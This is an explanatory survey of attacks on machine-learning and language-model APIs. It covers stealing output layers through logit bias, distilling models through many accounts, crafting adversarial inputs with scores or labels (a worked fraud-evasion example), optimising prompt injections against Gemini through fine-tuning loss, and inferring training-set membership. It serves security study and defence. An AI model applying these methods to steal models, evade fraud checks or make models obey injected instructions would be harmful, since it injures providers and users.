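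After Carlini and colleagues contacted them, OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. The changes don't seem to have stopped it completely. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025), a study of how to recover hidden prompts, still described OpenAI's API as offering logit bias and the log-probability of the most likely token. A caller can use these to find any token's log-probability by searching for the smallest bias that makes the model choose that token. This takes several queries per token, whereas one query used to cover four tokens, so the changes mainly made the attack more expensive.

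Later work has made recovery of the last layer more exact. Many models scale the hidden vector to a fixed length before the last layer, so all hidden vectors lie on a sphere. Multiplying by $W$ stretches the sphere into an ellipsoid, whose shape gives further information about $W$. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) gives an algorithm that calculates the output layer's parameters by fitting this shape to log-probabilities. The 2024 attacks recovered only differences between logits, because softmax gives the same probabilities if every logit rises by the same amount. *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (2026) shows how to recover the original logits from the rounding that happens when the server adds a caller's bias.

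Nobody in these studies recovered weights below the last layer, and this may be impossible from logits alone. Khilar (2026), in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, built a toy model with a second layer underneath and showed that 1,792 of the 2,048 weights in one of its matrices could change without affecting any output. The model's inputs never used those weights, so no number of queries would reveal them. Khilar's model is tiny, and a real language model sees much more varied inputs, so the proportion of hidden weights may be very different. But the example shows that a better technique would not fully solve the problem, because the outputs can lack information about some weights.

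A copy can behave like the original model without having the same weights. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) applies the idea of rank to a whole model, using a table of logits with a row for each possible beginning of a text and a column for each possible continuation. It gives a theoretical guarantee that, if this table has low rank, a learner with approximate logits can build a model with nearly the same distribution of outputs.

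### Copying by imitation

Most people who want a rival's model want its abilities and don't care about its weights. It is more practical for them to ask the model many questions and distil the answers into their own model. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, call the result a substitute model and use *fidelity* for how closely it matches the original.

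Scores make distillation more efficient. If the fraud firm returns only "fraud" for two payments, they look the same to the student model. If it returns 0.57 for one and 0.99 for the other, the student also learns that the first was nearly acceptable. *Caliber* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of defences, notes that an attacker can train a copy with far fewer examples from full lists of scores than from labels.

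But distillation doesn't require scores. One answer from a language model may contain hundreds of tokens, each of which is a training example, and a worked solution to a maths problem teaches the steps as well as the result. Diao, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling*, distinguish copying one skill, such as mathematics or programming, from copying a model's general ability to follow instructions. General copying needs questions from many fields and usually much more data, so they consider copying a single skill the more pressing threat. In the standard analysis they use, the gap between a student model's performance on its training data and on new questions shrinks with the square root of the number of independent answers, so halving it takes four times as many. This gives a distiller a reason to collect answers through many accounts at once.

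Anthropic has reported campaigns of this kind against its model Claude. According to Wang and colleagues' summary of the report, operators trying to reproduce Claude's capabilities used about 24,000 accounts to interact with the API more than 16 million times. Diao and colleagues add that the campaigns focused on a few valuable skills, including reasoning, tool use and coding.

The accounts averaged roughly 670 interactions each, which many honest business customers would exceed, so the campaigns are hard to recognise from the volume of any single account. Anthropic therefore had to infer which accounts belonged together and what their operators wanted. The figures measure how much the operators collected, not how much it improved any other model. The training is ordinary distillation, and it counts as extraction only because the operators lacked permission.

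### What if the API returns only labels?

The fraud firm could return only "fraud" or "honest" instead of scores. Its original one-input classifier had a fraud logit of $0.01a - 2.2$, where $a$ is the amount in dollars. A shop that sees scores needs two queries to find the 0.01 and the −2.2. If it sees only labels, it can still search for the amount at which the answer changes, halving the range with each query. If payments can be anything up to \$50,000, about 16 queries find the cut-off of \$220 to the nearest dollar.

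The shop still can't find the coefficient 0.01, because a classifier with a logit of $0.02a - 4.4$ would give each payment the same label as the original model, although its scores would be different. A copy made from labels can therefore match all of a model's decisions without matching its scores.

Tramèr and colleagues measured the extra cost for small models in 2016. The table gives their average numbers of queries, with prices calculated at 50 cents per 1,000 queries, the minimum that Google then set for model owners who charged other users:

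| Type of model | Queries with scores | Queries with labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic, two classes | 41 (\$0.02) | 2,050 (\$1) |
| Logistic, several classes | 260 (\$0.13) | 26,000 (\$13) |
| Small neural network | 5,410 (\$2.71) | 108,200 (\$54) |

Without the scores, an attacker needed 20 to 100 times as many queries, but the totals in the last column would still hardly deter a fraudster. Removing the scores protects the neural network more than this ratio suggests, because the copy made from labels was also less accurate. It agreed with the original on 99.16% of test inputs, compared with more than 99.9% for the copy made from scores. The researchers doubted that copying such a network from labels would be worthwhile for an attacker who only wanted to avoid paying for predictions.

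In 2024, Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to recover a language model's full outputs from an API without logit bias, so removing that option would have stopped their attack. Removing it would do little against someone who distils from the model's text, because the provider must still return the text that customers pay for.

No one yet knows how many queries a provider can safely allow. Published attacks show only how many are enough to copy a model. Zhao and colleagues wrote in 2025 that existing theory could not establish the basic limits of extraction, and Wang and colleagues still described the minimum number of queries as an open problem in 2026.

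### What the copy can and can't do

A copy matches the original model best on inputs like those the attacker used to make it. When Tramèr and colleagues copied their small network with 1,112 queries, the copy agreed with the original on 98.17% of realistic inputs but only 94.32% of random inputs. A model distilled from another model's answers to programming questions has the same weakness on a larger scale, because its training data doesn't include the original's answers to medical questions.

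The copy also doesn't change after the attacker makes it. A shop that copies the fraud firm's March model misses whatever the firm learns in April. It can make a new copy each month, but for a logistic model that takes another $d+1$ queries each time. The shop doesn't get the training table either, so it can't correct the model's mistakes by looking at the reports behind them.

These gaps matter much less to a fraudster than to a competitor that wants to sell the copy. A fraudster can test thousands of invented payments on a copy, where the firm sees none of the failed attempts, and send the real API only the ones that pass. Even a poor copy may be good enough for this. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which copies that agreed with the original only about 80% of the time still helped attackers find inputs that fooled it.

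Copying a model can also be a first step towards recovering its training data. Tramèr and colleagues studied a face-recognition model trained on photographs of 40 people. An earlier attack took about 20,600 queries to reconstruct one recognisable face, or about 800,000 for all 40. They instead copied the model with 41,216 queries and ran the attack on the copy. The faces looked the same as those reconstructed from the original model.

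## How do scores and gradients help an attacker craft harmful inputs?

A fraudster with a stolen card wants to know which details of a payment to change so that the fraud firm's classifier lets it through. Anyone who has the model's weights can calculate which changes to make, including a shop that recovered the weights from scores.

The firm's classifier for suspicious payments has a fraud logit of $2x_1 - x_2 + 0.5$. Suppose the firm keeps the weights but replaces the two yes-or-no inputs with measurements. Now $x_1$ is the distance from the cardholder's home to the delivery address, in hundreds of kilometres, and $x_2$ is the number of years the customer has bought from the shop. A new customer who orders to an address 100 km from home is at the point (1, 0). The logit is 2.5, the score is 0.924, and the shop blocks the payment.

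The fraudster can change both inputs but doesn't want to change either by more than some amount $\varepsilon$. The best plan is to move each input against the sign of its weight, so the distance goes down and the customer's history goes up. The log-odds become

$$2(1-\varepsilon) - \varepsilon + 0.5 = 2.5 - 3\varepsilon$$

Any $\varepsilon$ above 2.5/3 (about 0.83) makes this negative and flips the decision. With $\varepsilon = 0.84$, the address is 16 km from the cardholder's home and the customer's account is about ten months old. The score is then 0.495, so the payment goes through.

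Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave the general formula:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $J$ is the model's error on input $x$ when the right answer is $y$, $\theta$ is the weights, and $\nabla_x J$ is the gradient of the error with respect to the input. The sign function replaces each entry of the gradient with +1 or −1 (or 0 if the entry is 0). Every entry of $x$ with a nonzero gradient therefore moves by the same amount, in the direction that increases the error. For logistic regression, no other change within the same limit increases the error more. For a neural network, the formula only approximates the most damaging change, because the gradient changes as the input moves.

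Researchers call the altered input an *adversarial example* and its use against a working model an *evasion attack*. NIST's taxonomy, as Kiribuchi and colleagues describe it, separately lists evasion by attackers who can only query the model.

### Why tiny changes are enough

The fraudster had to move the delivery address by 84 km, but an attacker can fool a model with more inputs by changing each one much less. If a linear model has $n$ weights of average size $m$, the sign step changes its logit by $\varepsilon m n$. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel. With an average weight of 0.01, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.0017 would overcome log-odds of 2.5. On a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness), that is less than half the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image can record.

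The pixel changes add up only because they all move the logit in the same direction. Random noise of the same size raises the logit at some pixels and lowers it at others, so most of the effect cancels out.

Goodfellow and colleagues tried the sign step on a logistic model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when each pixel's value changed by 0.25, although people could still read the digits easily. A neural network misclassified 89.4% of altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Training a similar network on such examples, as NIST's PW.3.3 recommends, cut the error rate to 17.9%. Training with random noise instead left the rate at 86% or more.

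One proposed explanation for why the sign step works is that networks behave too much like linear models. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this by checking whether an image and its altered version fall in the same region where the network is exactly linear. The two images did not, and the network was less linear in the direction of the sign step than in random directions. The sign step still fools networks, but this explanation is at best incomplete.

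### Replacing the gradient with scores

A caller with only query access can't calculate a gradient but can estimate one by nudging an input both ways and comparing the results. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, used this two-sided formula:

$$g_i \approx \frac{f(x + h\,u_i) - f(x - h\,u_i)}{2h}$$

The function $f$ is one the caller can compute from the scores, such as the log-odds. The step $h$ is small, and $u_i$ is a list with a 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere, so only one input changes at a time.

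For example, at (1, 0) a shop could ask about addresses 110 km and 90 km away. The scores are 0.937 and 0.909, which give log-odds of about 2.70 and 2.30. Dividing the difference of 0.40 by 0.2 gives 2, the weight on distance.

At two queries per input value, a full gradient estimate for the 224 by 224 image takes 301,056 queries, and an attack may need hundreds of estimates. Chen, Zhang and colleagues therefore estimated the gradient for only 128 values at a time, updated those values, and concentrated on pixels near the main object. They began with a coarse pattern of noise, which they enlarged to fit the image. They also noted that the estimates need not be accurate, because the sign step uses only their signs.

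### Random directions

Changing all the inputs at once makes each query more useful. The attacker picks a random direction, takes a small step forwards and backwards along it, and measures how fast the score changes. After doing this for several directions, the attacker multiplies each direction by its rate of change and averages the results.

The fraud classifier shows why this works. The log-odds rise by 2 − 1 = 1 for each unit of movement along the direction (1, 1), and by 3 along (1, −1). Multiplying each direction by its rise gives (1, 1) and (3, −3), which average to (2, −1), the exact gradient. Using two directions for two inputs saves no work, but with 150,528 inputs an attacker can use far fewer directions than inputs and still get a rough estimate that is good enough to act on.

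In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) tested this on Inception v3, an image classifier. Their attacks were *targeted*, meaning they had to make the classifier give a particular wrong answer chosen in advance, and they could not change any value in the image by more than 0.05. The last column shows the cost of the median attack at a rate of \$2.40 per 1,000 queries, the minimum that the image-recognition company Clarifai then charged heavy users of one service.

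| What the caller saw | Attacks that succeeded | Median queries | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores for every answer | 99.2% | 11,550 | \$28 |
| The top answer and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 | \$119 |
| The top answer only | 90% | 2.7 million | \$6,480 |

Inception v3 takes larger images, so one full two-sided estimate of the gradient would need 536,406 queries. With all the scores visible, a typical entire attack took about 2% of that number. Hiding every score except the top one made the attack take about four times as many queries, and hiding the top score too multiplied the number by another 54.

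Ilyas and colleagues also fooled Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that returned a varying number of labels with scores that weren't probabilities. *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient* (2019) estimated that one of their images took about 20,000 queries to make, with roughly 120 queries for each of 170 gradient estimates.

An attacker who has scores doesn't need a gradient. In *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2019), Guo, Gardner and colleagues picked a random direction, then added it to the image or subtracted it depending on how the score changed. Their code was under 20 lines long. *Square Attack* (2019) changed the colour of random squares and kept each change that helped. It fooled ResNet-50, another image classifier, with a median of 11 queries and an average of 73. Those figures aren't comparable with those in the table, because any wrong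 answer counted as a success in the Square Attack test.

Scores can be as useful as real gradients against some models. *Square Attack*, which uses only scores, reduced the accuracy of one digit-recognition network trained to resist attack to 92.58%. The best earlier attack, which used gradients, reduced it to 93.33%.

### What if the attacker sees only the label?

Suppose the fraud firm removes its scores and returns only "fraud" or "honest". The fraudster knows that the firm blocks the payment at (1, 0) and accepts one at (0, 1), which is a delivery to the cardholder's home for someone who has been a customer for a year. The halving search that found the \$220 cut-off also works along the line between these two payments, and ten queries find where the label changes to within a thousandth of the distance. The label changes 83% of the way from the blocked payment to the accepted one. The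 sign step found the same point because, in this example, the line happens to run in the sign step's direction.

With thousands of inputs, a straight line usually crosses the boundary too far from the original to be useful. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, dealt with this by walking along the boundary:

1. Start with an image that the model already labels wrongly, such as random noise. For a targeted attack, start with a real image of the target.
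2. Take a random sideways step that stays at the same distance from the original image.
3. If the label is still wrong, take a small step towards the original.
4. Keep the new image if the label is still wrong, and repeat.

Their method used about 1.2 million queries per image on ResNet-50 before it stopped improving, while an attack with gradients needed 7 predictions and 37 gradient calculations. But an attacker using their method can stop much earlier. In one example, after about 10,000 queries, people could clearly see a cat in an image that the model still labelled a Dalmatian.

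Brendel and colleagues also attacked two Clarifai models that recognised brands and celebrities, without giving their attack program the scores the models returned. The attack succeeded, although these models were harder to fool than the research models and some of the altered images had slightly visible noise.

Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, got more information from each label by estimating the direction of the gradient at the boundary. Their method takes many small random steps from a point on the boundary, adds up the steps that keep the wrong label, subtracts those that don't, and averages the result. On the boundary of the fraud classifier, the four diagonal steps would give the direction (−1, 0), which means "reduce the distance". This is roughly right but misses the smaller weight on the customer's history. A label shows only which side of the boundary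 a step landed on, so the attacker needs many more random steps to recover the rest.

On small colour photographs, 1,000 queries were enough to fool a classifier on about 70% of images without changing any pixel value by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The method of Brendel and colleagues needed 20,000 queries to do as well. Targeted attacks on large photographs were much harder. After 20,000 queries, the median change was still 0.091, nearly twice the limit Ilyas and colleagues had set. *ADBA* (2024) later reported better results than four leading label-only methods on six image classifiers, so the older query counts are not a reliable guide to what an attacker needs now.

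### Attacking a copy instead

A fraudster can avoid most of these queries by attacking a copy of the model. The copy's weights only need the right signs, because the sign step ignores their sizes. If a shop's copy of the fraud classifier had weights of 1.6 and −0.7 instead of 2 and −1, the sign step would produce the same changes to a payment.

*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) tested this on neural networks and other models. The researchers generated inputs, collected the target's labels for them, and trained a substitute on the results. They then used their full access to the substitute to craft adversarial examples, which they sent to the target. A classifier hosted by MetaMind misclassified 84.24% of them, one hosted by Amazon 96.19%, and one hosted by Google 88.94%. All the models were in the researchers' own accounts. The study found that the gradients of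 the substitute and the target were correlated, which helps to explain why the same changes worked on both.

The two models can be of different types. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) describes attacks on models at Amazon and Google whose types the attackers didn't know. It concludes from the results that Amazon's model was a logistic regression.

Transfer is less reliable for complex images. Brendel and colleagues wrote in 2017 that nobody had yet shown that substitutes trained on synthetic inputs worked beyond simple images such as digits. Ilyas and colleagues noted that adversarial examples often failed to transfer when the attacker wanted a particular wrong answer. Training the target on such examples from several other models also helped protect it.

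Label-only and transfer attacks are the main evidence that hiding scores doesn't remove the flaw. The model still makes the same mistakes on the same inputs, and they are only harder for an attacker to find. In Spring and colleagues' terms, this is an algorithm-level flaw, so changing one program's API doesn't fix it.

### Searching for words

An attacker can change a language model's input by replacing one word or token with another, then check whether the replacement helped. Words can't be adjusted by a small numerical amount such as 0.01.

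Suppose an attacker controls part of a document that a model will read, like the job candidate who hid a line in a CV. The attacker wants the model to produce a particular answer, made up of tokens $t_1$ to $t_k$. A search can try to increase the log-probability of that answer:

$$\log P(\text{answer}) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \log P(t_i \mid \text{prompt}, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

If the attacker's target answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8, the whole answer has a probability of 0.04. Suppose one replacement in the document raises the first probability to 0.2, which raises the probability of the whole answer to 0.08. The model will probably still write something else, so an attacker who sees only its text learns nothing. An attacker who sees the token probabilities knows that the replacement doubled the chance of success, and can keep it and try another. An attacker with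 full access can also use gradients to choose which replacements to test first.

The resulting text often looks like gibberish around an ordinary instruction. Providers have made the search harder by returning few or no log-probabilities, but some offered another number that served the same purpose.

### The loss from a fine-tuning service

A fine-tuning service lets customers train a provider's model on their own examples, each pairing an input with the desired answer. The service reports the *loss*, which measures how far the model was from giving that answer. It may also let them choose the *learning rate*, which controls how much each example changes the model.

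Labunets, Pandya and colleagues (2025), in *Fun-tuning*, realised that a learning rate close to zero would leave the model practically unchanged while the service still reported the loss. An attacker can then use a training job to measure how likely the model is to give a chosen answer. They tested this on Google's Gemini models.

The researchers first had to find out what the loss measured, because Google's documentation didn't explain it. They compared it with average log-probabilities from another Google service and found an almost perfect correlation for long answers. For short answers the signal was noisier, but the candidate with the lowest loss was usually among the best few. Google also shuffled the examples before reporting their losses, but it used the same order for every dataset of a given size, so the researchers could work out the order once and reuse it.

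The researchers tested 40 prompt injections from PurpleLlama, Meta's collection of security tests. In each one, a document contained an instruction that conflicted with the user's request. The search looked for 40 tokens to place around the instruction, and an attack counted as successful only if the model obeyed it without mentioning anything odd. To measure how much the loss contributed, the researchers repeated the search with random numbers in place of the losses.

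| Model | Original injection | Search with random numbers | Search with the real loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 42.5% | 61.3% | 82.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 27.5% | 43.8% | 65.3% |

The loss added about 21 percentage points on both models. Random changes had already added 16 to 19 points, partly because the researchers kept the best result from many attempts for each injection. An attacker can run the random search by looking only at the model's answers, so much of the increase would have remained even if the loss had been hidden.

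Each injection took 90 training jobs, most of which scored 1,000 candidates, for a total of about 90,000. Each search took around 15 hours on Gemini 1.0 Pro and 60 hours on 1.5 Flash. Google didn't charge for the training jobs, and all the attacks together cost less than \$10. When the injected instruction sent the user to a fake password-reset page, the attacks succeeded in only about 10% of cases on 1.5 Flash and 20% on 1.0 Pro.

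Google's earlier tests on Gemini 1.5 had success rates of only 0–9%, even with internal access and 15 million queries. Those tests looked for one piece of text that would work in many situations, whereas Labunets and colleagues ran a separate search for each injection. The task is easier for an attacker who knows roughly what the victim's prompt looks like.

Labunets and colleagues told Google about the problem in November 2024. In early April 2025, Google set a much higher minimum learning rate, which prevented customers from leaving the model almost unchanged. It also required the service to process at least four examples at a time, so customers could no longer match each loss to a single input. OpenAI had begun enforcing a higher minimum learning rate around January 2025, before the researchers reported anything to it.

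These limits hurt honest customers, some of whom want low learning rates because they make training more stable. For this reason, Labunets and colleagues doubted that such restrictions would work as a general solution.

### Does score access still matter?

The loss signal may matter less for newer models. When the researchers tried attacks developed with Gemini 1.5 Flash's loss signal on Gemini 2.0 Flash, 89.0% succeeded, compared with 85.5% of attacks from the random-number search, a difference within the margin of error. The researchers suggested that the newer model was better at following instructions, including injected ones. They didn't run the search on 2.0 Flash directly, so a loss signal from that model might have helped more.

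All three models are old, and developers have since put a lot of work into resisting prompt injection, so these percentages should not be taken as rates for current models. The comparison with random numbers is worth repeating on each new model, because it separates the score's contribution from the effect of repeated attempts alone.

There is also less evidence about defences in real use than about attacks. Zhou and colleagues reviewed 120 studies of language-model services and found that researchers had tested defences on production services at less than half the rate for attacks.

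It is harder to establish how often criminals use these methods. The attacks on MetaMind, Amazon, Google and Clarifai were all researchers' experiments, and Labunets and colleagues used none of their injections against real users. They also reported that their training jobs looked the same to the provider as ordinary ones. A provider could therefore host such a search without noticing, so a low number of reported cases would not be good evidence that attackers were not using the method. The fraud firm has a similar problem, since a shop probing the classifier and a shop with unusual customers can both send a long run of nearly identical payments.

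## What can a caller learn about the training data?

A caller can also use scores to infer whether a particular record was in the training set, which can reveal something about the person it describes. This is called *membership inference*. It works because training lowers a model's error on the examples it uses, so the model is usually slightly more confident about them than about similar examples outside the training set.

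For example, suppose the fraud firm's API returns its word scores, which count one imaginary honest payment and one imaginary fraudulent payment for every word. A caller wants to know whether the household at Thornwick Cottage has bought anything from the firm's client shops, and no other household's delivery notes contain "Thornwick". The score for "Thornwick" is 1/2 if the household isn't in the training table, and 2/3 if the table holds one honest payment from it.

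The simplest membership test uses the loss. For an honest payment, the loss is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigned to "honest". The table compares "Thornwick" with "gift", a word that 98 other honest payments already contain.

| Word in the note | Loss if the payment was not in training | Loss if it was |
|---|---|---|
| Thornwick | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| gift | 0.01 | 0.01 |

A tester who treats any loss below 0.5 as a sign of membership classifies Thornwick correctly in both cases. But the same threshold also marks every honest "gift" payment as a member, because a loss that low can mean either that the model was trained on the record or that the record is easy to predict.

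### Comparing with models that never saw the record

Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, dealt with this by judging each record against its own history. The attacker trains many models on similar data, half of them with the record and half without, and notes how confident each one is about the right answer. The attacker then queries the target model and calculates a likelihood ratio:

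$$\Lambda = \frac{p(s \mid \text{trained with the record})}{p(s \mid \text{trained without it})}$$

Here $s$ is the log-odds of the probability that the target gives to the right answer, and the attacker assumes that each group's values follow a bell curve. Suppose $s$ is 3.8, the models trained with the record average 4, those trained without it average 2, and both groups have a standard deviation of 1. The ratio is then about 5, which is fair evidence of membership. For an easier record with averages of 4.2 and 4 and the same standard deviation, an $s$ of 3.8 gives a ratio of 0.94, which is almost no evidence either way.

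The researchers tested both methods on a classifier trained on 25,000 small colour photographs, with another 25,000 held back. The loss test was right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, but it could not reliably identify members. Of the 1% of images with the lowest loss, only 48% had been in training. When each test was set to wrongly flag 0.1% of non-members, the loss test identified none of the members and the likelihood-ratio test identified 8.4%. Average accuracy showed little of this difference, because the likelihood-ratio test was right only about 64% of the time.

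Carlini and colleagues give another example of why averages mislead. In it, one test determines with certainty whether a person's data was in the training set for 0.1% of people and guesses for everyone else, while a second test is right 50.05% of the time for everybody. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first exposes anyone. If the training set came from a clinic, learning that a person's data was in it could reveal an illness.

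The ratio test normally requires a lot of training, but a shop can do a version with much less because the fraud firm retrains its model every month. If the shop saved April's scores, it already has results from a model trained without May's new records. If the score for "Thornwick" rises from 0.5 in April to 0.667 in May, the shop can guess that the household's payment has just entered the table.

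### Rebuilding a face from scores

Membership inference requires a candidate record to test. *Model inversion* instead uses the model's scores to construct an input that the model strongly associates with a given answer. With a face-recognition model and a person's name, the attacker starts with a blank image and repeatedly changes its pixels to raise the score for that name. The search is much like the one used to find an adversarial example, but the aim is to produce a likeness of the person.

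*Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* (Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart, 2015) describes an attack that reconstructs faces from models trained on photographs of 40 people. Skilled crowd workers shown a reconstructed face could pick the right person from a line-up up to 95% of the time. Tramèr and colleagues later made the attack more efficient by copying the model first.

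Carlini and colleagues point out that inversion recovers the general features of a class, not a particular training example. It threatened privacy here because each class contained photographs of one person, taken in similar conditions. The fraud firm's "fraud" class covers many people, so inverting it would produce a typical suspicious payment, perhaps one that nobody ever made.

### What a shared gradient contains

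In *federated learning*, several organisations train one model without pooling their data. Each uses its own records to calculate a gradient, which shows how the model's error changes with each weight, and sends only that gradient to a central server. An ordinary model API doesn't return this gradient, so the possible attacker is someone who controls the server or can read the messages.

For a small model, the server can recover a record by division. Take the fraud classifier with logit $2x_1 - x_2 + 0.5$, and suppose a shop trains on one honest payment to an address 150 km away from a customer of two years' standing, so $x = (1.5, 2)$. The logit is 1.5 and the model's probability of fraud is 0.818. The right answer was 0, so the prediction is 0.818 too high. For logistic regression, the gradient for each weight is this difference multiplied by the weight's input, and the gradient for the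 offset is the difference itself:

$$(0.818 \times 1.5,\ \ 0.818 \times 2,\ \ 0.818) = (1.226,\ 1.635,\ 0.818)$$

Dividing the first two numbers by the last returns 1.5 and 2, which are the payment's details.

If the shop averages the gradients of several payments, this division gives only a blend of the payments. For neural networks, *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (Zhu, Liu and Han, 2019) uses a search instead. The search starts with random inputs and labels, calculates the gradient they would produce, and adjusts them until that gradient matches the shared one. It recovered close copies of training images, but only for batches of up to eight images and sizes of up to 64 by 64 pixels. *Inverting Gradients* (Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues, 2020) then reconstructed larger images and found that averaging over several images did not reliably protect them. Sharing gradients instead of raw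 data is therefore not enough to keep the data private.

### Text that a language model has memorised

A language model can sometimes reproduce its training text word for word. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) describes the standard test. The tester takes a 100-token passage from the training data, gives the model the first 50 tokens, and checks whether it produces the other 50 exactly.

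*LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) reports such a test on several open models, with ten attempts per passage. OLMo 3, a model whose developers publish its training data, reproduced the continuation in 1.28% of attempts. It succeeded at least once on 1.8% of the passages, and it reproduced these memorised passages in about seven of every ten attempts.

An average like this can hide extreme cases. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) examined 200 books and 14 models and found that memorisation varied widely by book and by model. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B appeared to have memorised most of several books, and some in full.

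A model can output text that matches its training data without having memorised it. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) gives the example of asking a model to repeat a passage in its prompt, which capable models do equally well with text they never trained on. A fair test therefore compares the results with those for similar passages that weren't in the training data.

### The dispute over large language models

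A caller who can see token probabilities can calculate a language model's loss on any passage, so membership tests seem easy to apply. Early studies reported good results, with an AUC of about 0.8. (AUC is the chance that a test ranks a random member above a random non-member, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.)

Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tried five tests on models with up to 12 billion weights. They took members and non-members from the original training and test portions of the same dataset. No test scored above 0.6, except on computer code. One reason was that the models had trained on a huge amount of text and seen each document roughly once, which left little trace of any one document. Another was that non-members can share much of their text with the training data. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences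 in the unseen Wikipedia articles also appeared in the training data.

The earlier successes seem to have come largely from the way the test sets were built. One popular set, WikiMIA, took its members from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and its non-members from pages about events from 2023 onwards. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, separated the two groups by the words on the pages, without querying any model. At a 5% false-positive rate they caught 94.7% of the members, while the best published attack had caught 43.2%. They also beat the published attacks on seven other test sets. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, a review of the field, found the same flaw in six sets and recommended that researchers assign texts to training at random.

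These criticisms show that the early evidence was bad, but language models may still leak information about their training data. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) trained more than 4,000 models to run the likelihood-ratio test properly. The test beat guessing, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 under typical training conditions. Training repeatedly on the same data helped the attacker. For one small model, the AUC was 0.620 after one pass over the data and 0.744 after two passes over half as much data.

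Hayes and colleagues also found that detecting whether a text was in the training data is a different problem from extracting it. Of the 1,000 texts that their test ranked as most likely to be in the training data, 713 were, but even the easiest of those to extract would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

**Fine-tuned models.** Leakage is much stronger after fine-tuning, which often repeats a small dataset several times. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) compared each fine-tuned model with its public original. It looked only at tokens the fine-tuned model had predicted wrongly, and measured whether fine-tuning had still made the right token more likely. For Llama-2-7B fine-tuned on news articles, this identified 99.0% of training-set members at a 1% false-positive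 rate. With LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, the figure fell to 17.6%. The weak results on pretraining data should therefore not reassure a company that fine-tunes a model on private records.

### A coin-flip experiment from October 2026

*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on pretraining. The researchers arranged their own documents in 7,814 pairs, matched for source, length and difficulty, and flipped a coin to choose one from each pair. They then repeated the last stage of training for OLMo 2 1B, a model with a billion weights, with the chosen documents inserted. They compared the result with the original developers' run, which was identical except for the inserted documents.

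The main results cover documents that the model saw once:

| Model available for comparison | AUC for one document | Matched pairs needed to detect a collection |
|---|---|---|
| Public version from before the last stage | 0.603 | 87 |
| Same training in a different order | 0.745 | 14 |
| Identical run without the documents | 0.767 | 13 |

The last column gives the number of pairs needed for an 80% chance of detection at the 5% significance level. Without a comparison model, the best AUC was 0.566. Even with the identical run, which no real attacker would have, the test identified only 3.8% of members at a 1% false-positive rate. If one candidate document in 500 were a member, more than 99% of the documents flagged would not be members.

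How much a caller can learn also depends on the document. With a separate threshold for each source and the identical run for comparison, the test detected 52.0% of short posts from StackExchange, a question-and-answer site, but only 5.5% of full scientific papers.

*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) got somewhat better results without a comparison model. The best of its 18 tests had an average AUC of 0.68 on models from the same family, and curated maths problems were especially easy to detect. The researchers matched members and non-members for quality, date and vocabulary where they could, but not for difficulty, which may explain part of the difference. When they deliberately mismatched the two groups, AUCs moved by up to 0.42, so a test that scores well on one set of texts may be worthless on another.

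As of late 2026, nobody can reliably show that one ordinary document was in a large model's training data if the model trained on it only once. Someone with a dozen or more documents has a much better chance, but needs matched documents that were certainly not in the training data and a comparison model close to the one being tested. A publisher suing over its archive might be able to supply the matched documents, but few outsiders could retrain a commercial model to get the comparison model. Most of these tests also need token probabilities, which a provider can withhold.

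### Differential privacy and duplicates

*Differential privacy* is a mathematical limit on how much one record can affect the result of training:

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

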